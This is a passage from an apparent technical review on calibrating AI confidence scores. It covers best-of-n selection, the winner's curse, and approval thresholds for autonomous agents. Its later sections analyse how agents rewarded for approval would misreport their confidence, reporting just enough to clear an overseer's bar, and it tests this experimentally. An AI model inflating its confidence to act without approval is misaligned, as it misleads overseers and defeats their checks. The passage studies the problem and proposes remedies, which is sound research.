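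Damani and colleagues found a similar pattern with RLCR, the method that rewards a language model for both correctness and a low Brier score. They sampled several responses from the model trained on HotpotQA and averaged the results over seven sets of questions. A vote weighted by stated confidence was more accurate than a majority vote or the most confident response, and all three improved with more samples. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reported results close to RLCR's for models trained with a related method. But the samples included a correct answer far more often than any of these rules picked one.

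Choosing a well-calibrated model's most confident answer doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, although Damani and colleagues argue that it will. A score equal to each question's success rate is calibrated, but it is the same for every answer to that question. RLCR applies the Brier score to each response individually, so a model that can detect which of its eight attempts contains a mistake gets a higher reward by giving that attempt lower confidence. But it can also get much of the reward just by recognizing hard questions, which doesn't help it choose among answers to the same question.

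### A scorer trained to choose

Developers can instead train a separate scorer on answers they have marked as correct or incorrect. *SCATR* (Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence scores based on token probabilities often did little better than choosing at random. Its scorer is a small network that takes the model's internal state at the end of a response as input and estimates whether the response is correct. Training it typically takes a few hundred problems, with 16 responses to each.

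The researchers trained the scorer on one set of problems and tested it on another. The scorer chose at least as well as the best token-probability score, with gains of up to 9.1 percentage points in mathematics and 6.1 in programming. It also beat a much larger scorer with 1.5 billion parameters in seven of eight programming comparisons. The small scorer reached 93.2% on HumanEval, a programming test, with responses from the open model GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 89.8% for the large one.

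The C in SCATR stands for "calibrated", but here the word means that the researchers fitted the scorer to labeled answers. Its output isn't designed to be a calibrated probability. The training loss multiplies the term for correct answers by a weight w, the number of incorrect training answers divided by the number of correct ones. If an answer has probability q of being correct, the ideal output is

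wq / (wq + 1 − q).

Suppose 80% of the training answers are correct, so w = 0.25. An answer with q = 0.8 then has an ideal output of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. The loss makes the scorer underconfident, but the output still rises with q, so the best answer ranks first. A developer who wanted to show users the score could recalibrate it without changing which answer is chosen.

Asking a model to compare two answers to the same question also focuses it on how they differ, but its probabilities may be unreliable. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested this on 490 pairs. When the judge model gave the first answer a 60% to 80% chance of being better, that answer was better only 46% of the time. Probabilities taken from the judge's tokens were further off on average than those it stated when asked.

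### The winner's curse

Choosing the highest of several estimates favors those that are too high. In auctions this is known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that whenever people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

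If three options have the same true value and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, it is too high by about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The effect is smaller when the true values differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that if the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. If they are two standard deviations apart, the average error is 0.21, and the option with the highest estimate is the best one 92% of the time.

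Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for the best of n items scored by one judge, when true quality and errors both follow normal distributions. The chosen item's score is too high on average by

√(V(1 − λ)) × m_n,

where V is the variance of the errors and λ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. The last factor, m_n, is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.42 for n = 8 and 2.34 for n = 64. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and λ is one half, the chosen score is too high by 0.10 with eight items and 0.17 with 64.

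This overestimate doesn't make the choice wrong. With λ at one half, the true quality of the chosen item rises above the average by the same 0.10 and 0.17. *Valuing Winners* (2026) observes that when choosing between treatments after an experiment, the loss from a bad choice depends only on which option was chosen, not on its estimate. The estimate matters if someone uses it afterwards, for example to decide whether the chosen answer is good enough to act on.

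A second selection step can make the overestimate worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that test well. Suppose a change lowers performance by one point, the test's random error has a standard deviation of one point, and the system accepts the change only if the test shows a gain. When such a change is accepted, its test result is on average 1.53 points too high, so a loss of one point looks like a gain of about half a point.

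### When more answers make the choice worse

Under Arbuzov's formula, drawing more answers always raises the quality of the chosen one. With real confidence scores, accuracy can stop rising or even fall, because some of the errors in the scores are systematic. A larger sample is more likely to contain an answer with a fault that raises its score.

Kang and colleagues compared several confidence measures on a set of recent mathematics problems. Selection by self-certainty kept improving as the number of responses rose to 64, but selection by the other measures leveled off or declined after 16. The other measures gave longer responses higher scores, whether or not the extra length helped. One of them, based on the probabilities of the chosen tokens, also gave high scores to responses that repeated themselves and never reached an answer. Kang and colleagues excluded such responses from the comparison,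 so this measure might have done worse in practice.

The way a system combines scores can also lower accuracy. Kang and colleagues grouped the responses by final answer and chose the group with the highest average self-certainty. On MATH, this rule was right 46.9% of the time with eight responses and only 32.9% with 64, compared with 49.1% for taking the first answer. The winner's curse is the likely reason. A larger sample contains more odd answers that occur only once, and an average over one response is much noisier than an average over 30, so one of these odd answers will often have the highest average by luck.

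Sampling more responses doesn't always help trained scorers either. Shyamal and colleagues' scorer improved steadily on programming tasks as they sampled more, but on some mathematics tasks its accuracy leveled off or fell, especially with smaller models. A developer therefore has to choose the number of responses, n, by testing the score and the voting rule together.

### How choosing spoils calibration

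This example reuses the two kinds of question from the start of this section, easy ones with a success rate of 0.9 and hard ones with a success rate of 0.3. This time the model can't identify which kind it is answering, but each sampled answer comes with a signal, "high" or "low". The signal is "high" with probability 0.8 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones, whether or not the answer is right.

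Among all answers with a high signal, two thirds belong to easy questions, because 0.8 is twice 0.4. The share that is correct is therefore

(2/3) × 0.9 + (1/3) × 0.3 = 0.70.

Among answers with a low signal, one quarter are to easy questions, and the share correct is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. A calibrated model's confidence is 0.70 when the signal is high and 0.45 when it is low.

Suppose a system now draws eight answers to each question and keeps the most confident. At least one of the eight has a high signal on nearly every easy question and on 1 − 0.6⁸ = 98% of the hard ones. About 99% of the chosen answers therefore have a confidence of 0.70, but only 60% of them are correct. Selection has raised the ECE from 0 to about 0.10 without any change to the model.

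The easy questions produce twice as many high signals as the hard ones, but each question supplies only one chosen answer. Easy and hard questions are therefore almost equally common among the chosen answers, and about 60% of those answers are correct, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. If the system instead accepted every answer with a high signal, 70% of them would be correct. The proof for image classifiers that decline uncertain cases covers that rule because each score is considered separately. Under best-of-n, whether an answer is chosen depends on the scores of the others.

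Smith and Winkler's analysis helps explain when this matters. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the right estimate depends on everything known at the time of the choice. A confidence of 0.70 is correct for someone who has seen only the chosen answer's signal, but the system has seen all eight. If the other seven gave no further information about whether the chosen answer is correct, its confidence would remain calibrated. Here they do, because they help show whether the question is hard. Answers to the same question almost always have some factor like this in common.

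*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) predicts that best-of-n selection improves calibration when the selection rule doesn't reward high confidence with approval to act.

### Two repairs

One fix is to recalibrate on the chosen answers. The developer runs the whole procedure on labeled questions, finds that chosen answers with a confidence of 0.70 are right 60% of the time, and reports 0.60 instead. This correction works only for the number of answers per question used to fit it. If the system drew two answers per question instead of eight, 66% of the chosen answers with a confidence of 0.70 would be correct.

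The other repair is to calculate the confidence from all eight signals. If k of them are high, the odds that the question is easy are

2^k / 3^(8 − k),

because a high signal is twice as likely on an easy question and a low signal is three times as likely on a hard one. With eight high signals, the answer has a 0.90 chance of being correct. With six the chance is 0.83, with five 0.63, with four 0.40 and with two 0.30.

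Both repairs restore calibration, but the second also provides much more information:

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, its own confidence | 0 | 0.225 |
| Best of 8, its own confidence | 0.10 | 0.249 |
| Best of 8, recalibrated on chosen answers | 0 | 0.239 |
| Best of 8, calculated from all eight signals | 0 | 0.179 |

After the first repair, almost every chosen answer has a confidence of 0.60, so confidence hardly separates easy questions from hard ones. After the second repair, a system that requires a confidence of at least 0.8 can answer 42% of the questions and be right on 86% of those. Neither repair improves the choice of answer, because the signals don't distinguish between answers to the same question. The chosen answer is right 60% of the time in every case, no more often than a random one.

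*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a report by the company StartLux and two universities, documents the same effect in a real system. The system's verifier, a 9-billion-parameter model, estimates the probability that a response is correct. When responses were judged one at a time, those with a confidence of 80% to 90% were correct 92% of the time. When the system chose the highest-scoring of 32 responses, the chosen responses in that range were correct only 78% of the time, so the same model went from slightly underconfident to overconfident.

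One remedy, policy-aware calibration, fits the correction to the way the system selects or routes answers. It reduced the gaps between confidence and accuracy to at most 2.7 percentage points in 184 settings across four kinds of decision procedure.

Majority voting is a simple way to use all the samples, and the share of responses that agree can serve as the confidence in the chosen answer. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) describes the link between agreement and accuracy as a built-in advantage of voting, and extends it to long answers that don't match word for word. But 90% agreement doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that responses can share a mistake and agree strongly on a wrong answer. A developer who wants to show agreement as a probability of being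 correct therefore still needs to check it against labeled questions.

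## AI agents that need high confidence to act without approval

A company may let an AI agent carry out a task, such as changing a program or sending a payment, without a person's approval only if the agent reports high confidence. If training rewards the agent for completing tasks, it benefits from reporting enough confidence to act without approval. The report's accuracy and the decision it triggers then both affect the agent's reward. This gives the agent a reason to inflate its confidence, whereas under best-of-n the winner's curse inflates confidence by chance.

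### Forecasts that determine what happens next

Economists studied this problem in human experts first. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The company will choose whichever option looks better, then pay the expert for any improvement she made to the forecast for that option, measured with a scoring rule related to the Brier score. It can't score the other forecast, because nobody will see how that investment would have turned out.

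If the expert tells the truth, the company chooses wind. She hasn't improved the wind forecast, so she earns 0. If she claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and her correction to the solar forecast earns her 2/9 on average. She has no interest in either kind of energy and misreports only to control which of her forecasts the company will score. Othman and Sandholm (2010) first pointed out this flaw, in a scheme that Hanson had proposed in 1999.

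Chen and colleagues prove that truthful forecasting is the only best strategy if and only if the company gives every option some chance of being chosen. Suppose the company takes the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and divides the expert's payment by the probability of choosing the option it took. Each forecast then has its full weight on average, since 0.9 × 1/0.9 and 0.1 × 1/0.1 both equal 1. The expert now expects a payment of 0.22 if she is truthful. The false forecast for wind would lower her expected payment by 0.32, to −0.10. But the company must sometimes choose the option it believes is worse.

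The company can avoid this randomness by asking the expert only for a recommendation and paying her a share of the profit. She then does best to recommend the option with the highest expected profit. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) showed that a decision maker who acts on the reports can get truthful answers about little beyond the recommended action and its expected value. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other remedies, such as scoring forecasts against a substitute outcome or making forecasters compete for a fixed total score.

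### An expert with a stake in the decision

An agent that gains from acting has a more direct motive to misreport. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor rents it. The forecaster therefore has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain, even though the mayor can always score the forecast against the actual weather.

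Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster with a strictly proper score minus whatever she gains from the decision. If the rental is worth 0.04 to her in units of the Brier score, the mayor deducts 0.04 whenever he rents the hall. Her total then doesn't depend on the decision, so she does best by reporting her true belief. Boutilier proves that only payment rules of this form make the truth her unique best report.

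The mayor has to know how much the forecaster gains to deduct it. If he knows the amount only to within 0.01 and always deducts the lowest plausible value, she can gain at most 0.01 by misreporting. Under the Brier score, shifting a forecast by d worsens her expected score by d², so she will shift it by at most 0.1. The mayor's loss is also small, because she gains only by moving a forecast across his threshold, and near the threshold he is almost indifferent between the two venues. Keeping the threshold secret weakens her incentive but doesn't remove it, because she may be able to guess where it is.

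### Why a reward for approval breaks a proper score

Suppose an AI agent's action will succeed with probability p, and the agent reports a confidence of r. Training rewards it with the Brier score and with an extra γ if the overseer lets it act. The overseer approves a report of r with probability q(r). Leaving out the part of the Brier score that the report can't change, the agent's expected reward is

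γ × q(r) − (r − p)².

If q is the same for every report, the agent does best to report r = p. If q rises smoothly near p, a small overstatement d costs only d² but raises the chance of approval in proportion to d, so some overstatement always pays. The best report is

r = p + (γ/2) × q′(r),

where q′ is the slope of the approval rule. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* proves the general result that adding a smooth function of the report to a smooth strictly proper score keeps it strictly proper only if that function is constant.

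The simplest rule that depends on an agent's reported confidence approves the agent with a probability equal to that confidence. The rule's slope is 1, so nearly every agent overstates its confidence by the same amount, γ/2. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) note in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that anyone who knows this constant can subtract it to recover the agent's true confidence. But the rule is a poor safeguard, because an agent with a 30% chance of success still acts about 30% of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule can separate the agents an overseer should approve from the rest.

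Most overseers would instead set a bar and approve every report that reaches it. An agent whose confidence p is below the bar then gains nothing from an overstatement that still falls short of it. But the agent gains γ by reporting exactly the bar, with a penalty of (bar − p)², so it does this whenever the penalty is less than γ.

### Raising the bar

Suppose a successful action earns one point and a failed one loses four. The overseer then wants an agent to act alone only if its chance of success is at least 0.8, so it approves agents that report at least 0.8. Suppose also that agents are graded by the Brier score and value approval at 0.01 on that scale. An agent with a 0.75 chance of success loses 0.0025 in expected score by reporting 0.8, but gains 0.01 from approval. At a chance of 0.7, the loss and the gain are equal. All agents with a chance between 0.7 and 0.8 therefore report 0.8,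 and the overseer approves them.

If the overseer raises the bar to 0.9, the agent that breaks even is the one with a chance of exactly 0.8, because (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. Agents above 0.8 gain by reaching the bar, and agents below it would lose:

| True chance of success | Report, bar at 0.8 | Acts alone | Report, bar at 0.9 | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.65 | No | 0.65 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.75 | No |
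| 0.85 | 0.85 | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.95 | Yes |

Suppose there are 100 tasks, with chances of success spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. With the bar at 0.8, the overseer approves 75 tasks and earns 18.75 points on average. With the bar at 0.9, it approves 50 and earns 25 points, as many as it would with truthful agents and a bar of 0.8. The ECE is 0.0125 in both cases, because 25 reports are too high by an average of 0.05. Raising the bar moves the inflation to agents that the overseer should approve anyway, without reducing it.

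Lovén and Tarkoma call the raised bar the reserve report. An agent exactly at the overseer's break-even chance would lose as much in accuracy by reporting this value as it would gain from approval. Under the Brier score, the reserve report equals the break-even chance plus √γ, where γ is the value of approval to the agent. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this bar selects perfectly under every strictly proper score, although its position depends on the score. With a break-even chance of 0.6 and γ of 0.04, the bar is 0.80 under the Brier score and 0.73 under the logarithmic score. An overseer who used the Brier formula with the logarithmic score would set the bar at 0.80 and wrongly reject agents with chances between 0.6 and about 0.68.

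The reserve report depends on what one borderline agent would do, so the overseer doesn't need to know how many tasks are hard. This differs from an auction, where the seller's best reserve price depends on how the bidders' valuations are distributed.

The overseer doesn't need a sudden cut-off either. In the example, selection would still be perfect if the probability of approval rose linearly from 0 at a report of 0.85 to 1 at 0.9. A gentler slope causes some errors, but the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness, so it is tiny when the slope is only slightly too gentle.

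### When the reserve report fails

If approval is valuable enough, no confidence threshold can keep out every agent the overseer wants to exclude. Under the Brier score, an agent with a 0.8 chance of success loses an average of 0.04 by claiming certainty. If approval is worth 0.05, even agents with a 0.78 chance will claim certainty, and the overseer can't exclude them by raising the threshold above 1. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the overseer can still keep out every agent below 0.8 by approving claims of certainty only 80% of the time. This lowers the expected gain from claiming certainty to 0.04, but it also blocks a fifth of the good actions. The logarithmic score avoids the problem because its penalty for a wrong claim of certainty is infinite.

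Approval could easily be worth more than 0.04. Suppose a developer trained a language model with RLCR, which rewards both correctness and a low Brier score, but gave the point for a correct answer only if the overseer had also approved it. Approval would then be worth p, the answer's chance of being correct. If approval required a confidence of 0.8, the model would overstate its confidence on every answer with p between about 0.28 and 0.8. If approval required a confidence of 1, the model would claim certainty for any answer with p above 0.38.

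Lovén and Tarkoma suggest giving accuracy more weight in high-stakes uses, which makes approval less valuable by comparison. In this example, the Brier score would need about 20 times the weight of correctness for a bar of 1 to keep out answers below 0.8. But Damani and colleagues showed that too much weight on the Brier score rewards deliberate errors. At 20 times the weight, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn more than an honest attempt whose chance of success is below about 95%. Lovén and Tarkoma's model avoids this problem only because it treats the agent's choice of action as fixed.

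A developer could instead reward correct answers whether or not the overseer approves them, so that the agent gains nothing from approval itself. *Beyond Self-Resolution* describes a similar score for advisers that compares a recommendation with an outside outcome, even if the decision maker ignores the advice. Rewarding unapproved answers is possible in mathematics, where a program can check them, but harder for payments or medical treatments, because nobody sees the result unless the payment or treatment goes ahead.

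The overseer also has to know how much approval is worth relative to accuracy, which depends on the agent's training. If approval is worth 0.04 instead of 0.01, the bar of 0.9 lets through every agent with a chance above 0.7. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* points out that if the value of approval varies from task to task, there may be no single bar that selects perfectly. Lovén and Tarkoma cover only a single decision with two possible outcomes and leave repeated dealings between an agent and its overseer for later work.

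Even where the reserve report works, it protects only the overseer's decision. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a clinician who reads the same score to decide which patients are most urgent. With the bar at 0.9, every agent whose confidence is between 0.8 and 0.9 reports 0.9. Recalibration could replace 0.9 with the group's average of 0.85 but, as with binning, it couldn't separate the agents again. An insurer that based a premium on the report would have the same problem.

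Boutilier's deduction would restore truthful reports for these other users. The overseer would subtract 0.01 from the agent's reward each time it approved an action, and could then lower the threshold to 0.8. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this wouldn't improve the overseer's selection if a reserve report already exists. They also doubt that an overseer could make this deduction from an agent with no budget whose training rewards someone else controls.

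### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* adds the agent's choice of action to the problem. The paper defines three goals for the agent. Helpfulness means choosing the action with the highest task reward, calibration means reporting the true chance that the action will succeed, and autonomy means getting approval every time. It proves that no agent can fully achieve all three if, on some tasks, the most helpful action's chance of success is below the approval threshold.

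This follows because, on such a task, a fully helpful agent chooses an action whose chance is below the bar. If it reports that chance truthfully, its report is below the bar too, so the agent doesn't get approval.

Suppose a programming agent needs 80% confidence to act without approval. It could fix a fault properly by rewriting a module, which has a 60% chance of success, or it could patch one line, which has a 95% chance. The agent can propose the rewrite, report 60% and wait for a person, which gives up autonomy. It can propose the rewrite and claim 80%, which gives up calibration. Or it can patch the line and truthfully report 95%, which gives up some helpfulness. If the threshold is fixed, the agent can meet any two of these goals together as long as a safer action like the patch exists.

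The overseer loses little by choosing the first option. An overseer who sets the bar at 80% wants to stop actions with a 60% chance of success, so giving the agent full autonomy on such tasks would defeat the purpose. The theorem matters more as a warning to developers who reward all three goals at once, because the agent may then lose calibration, and that loss is the hardest to notice.

### Why average calibration is not enough

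The theorem depends on truthful reports for each task. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half its tasks and a 75% chance on the other half, and it reports 85% every time. It is calibrated on average and always exceeds an 80% threshold, even if it always chooses the most helpful action. It therefore achieves all three goals if calibration only has to hold on average.

The confidence threshold no longer screens out risky tasks, because the agent's reports don't show which tasks are risky. The researchers acknowledge this gap and argue that an overseer who judges actions one by one needs truthful reports. Expected calibration error (ECE) wouldn't reveal the problem, so an auditor would need to group the tasks by something other than reported confidence, such as task type, to find those with a 75% success rate.

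An audit can detect plain overstatement, but only with enough data. For confidence reports that aren't close to 0 or 1, the number of outcomes needed to detect an overstatement of Δ grows in proportion to 1/Δ². Detecting an overstatement of 5 percentage points therefore takes about four times as many outcomes as detecting one of 10 points.

### Two ways to keep reports truthful

The researchers propose two arrangements that preserve helpfulness and truthful reports but give up some autonomy. In the first, the overseer decides in advance which actions the agent may take alone. The agent passes all other actions to a person or a stronger model, along with any task where its chance of success is below the required threshold. The work still gets done if that person or model is as capable as the theory assumes. But the agent still gains from overstating its confidence, so the arrangement needs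 a way to enforce truthful reports, which the researchers assume exists.

In the second, one model chooses the action and another, the critic, reports the confidence. Training rewards the critic only for accuracy, so approval adds nothing to its reward and truthful reports earn the most. Several separate predictors of correctness already work similarly, including the selector that Terven and colleagues trained for a language model. In the researchers' version, tasks don't go ahead if the critic rates them below the threshold.

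The critic needs all the information the acting model has about its chance of success. A critic with small random errors can look almost perfectly calibrated and still let through a noticeable number of risky actions. If its typical error is σ, its calibration loss is proportional to σ², but the share of risky actions it wrongly lets through is proportional to σ. Halving the errors therefore cuts the calibration loss to a quarter but only halves the number of risky actions that get through.

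### An approval bonus in best-of-32 selection

The researchers tested their theory with Qwen2.5-7B on 40 arithmetic problems, 30 factual questions and 30 programming tasks. They drew up to 32 responses to each task and took the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities as its confidence. They then chose the response with the highest value of

bonus for reaching the bar − Brier score.

The bonus represents the agent's reward for approval. The experiments used confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and bonuses from 0 to 4.

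Without a bonus, choosing from 32 responses halved the Brier score compared with taking a single response. Adding a bonus of 4 when choosing from 32 made the score 41% worse than it was without a bonus. The researchers also looked at hard tasks, where the model's success rate in separate runs was below the bar. With the bar at 0.7, 18.6% of single responses to these tasks had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8. That share rose to 65.8% when the researchers chose from 32 responses with a bonus. It was 19.2% when they chose at random from the 32, so drawing more responses did not by itself cause the increase.

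These results depend heavily on the selection rule's use of the correct answers. Without a bonus, the rule could pick a confident correct response if there was one and otherwise the least confident wrong one. A deployed system doesn't have the correct answers, so the halved Brier score doesn't show that best-of-n improves calibration in normal use. The cluster just above the bar has a similar cause. If every response that reaches the bar is wrong, a rule that uses the correct answers will pick the least confident of them, which is the closest to the bar.

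The researchers also tried a rule that didn't use the correct answers. It chose responses with an average confidence of 0.96, and only 2.5% of those on hard tasks were just above the bar. But this rule favors extreme confidence even without a bonus, so it isn't a fair test of what a bonus does in deployment. A better test, which the researchers leave for future work, would replace the outcome in the Brier score with the model's estimated success rate on that task.

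The bonuses were also very large. The biggest possible penalty under the Brier score is 1, so with a bonus of 4, any response that reached the bar scored higher than any that didn't, however inaccurate its confidence was. Even the smallest bonus, 0.25, is 25 times the value of approval in the example with bars of 0.8 and 0.9. The experiment shows what happens when approval matters far more than accuracy, but it is weak evidence about the effect of modest rewards for approval.

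The researchers changed two of their five test criteria after setting them. They had planned to test whether the Brier score worsened steadily as the number of responses grew, but instead compared a large bonus with none at 32 responses. They also changed the statistical test for whether inflation rises with the bonus. They disclosed both changes and archived both versions. They then repeated the whole experiment on Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B and reached the same conclusion on all five tests, although the evidence that inflation rises with the bonus was weaker. These repeats make a chance result unlikely, but both used the same kind of selection rule.

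### Whether training would lead agents to inflate their reports

In this experiment, the researchers selected among the models' responses without training them, and took confidence from token probabilities rather than from the models' own statements. They had first asked the models to state their confidence, but 93% of the selected responses gave 100% and the rest gave 95%, so there was too little variation to study.

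The theory predicts that training would push reports upward. Suppose an agent's reports vary randomly and symmetrically around the true chance of success, and its reward combines the Brier score with a reward for approval. Reports that happen to exceed the approval threshold earn the extra reward, so training raises the average report, however small that reward is. But this result doesn't cover every way of training. An agent whose reports hardly vary may never discover that a much higher report would win approval, because small overstatements only reduce its reward for accuracy. If the variation is asymmetric, as it can be when reports must stay between 0 and 1, training can even push reports down.

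The paper also cites evidence that training on human preferences makes language models less calibrated. According to the researchers, that training does not score calibration, so the evidence does not show what happens when a reward for accuracy competes with one for approval.

Trained models exploit flawed rewards only some of the time, as Tan and colleagues found when they doubled the weight of the Brier score. A developer could test directly whether an agent inflates its confidence by training it twice, with the confidence threshold for acting without approval set at 0.7 and then at 0.9, and checking whether its reports cluster just above the threshold each time.
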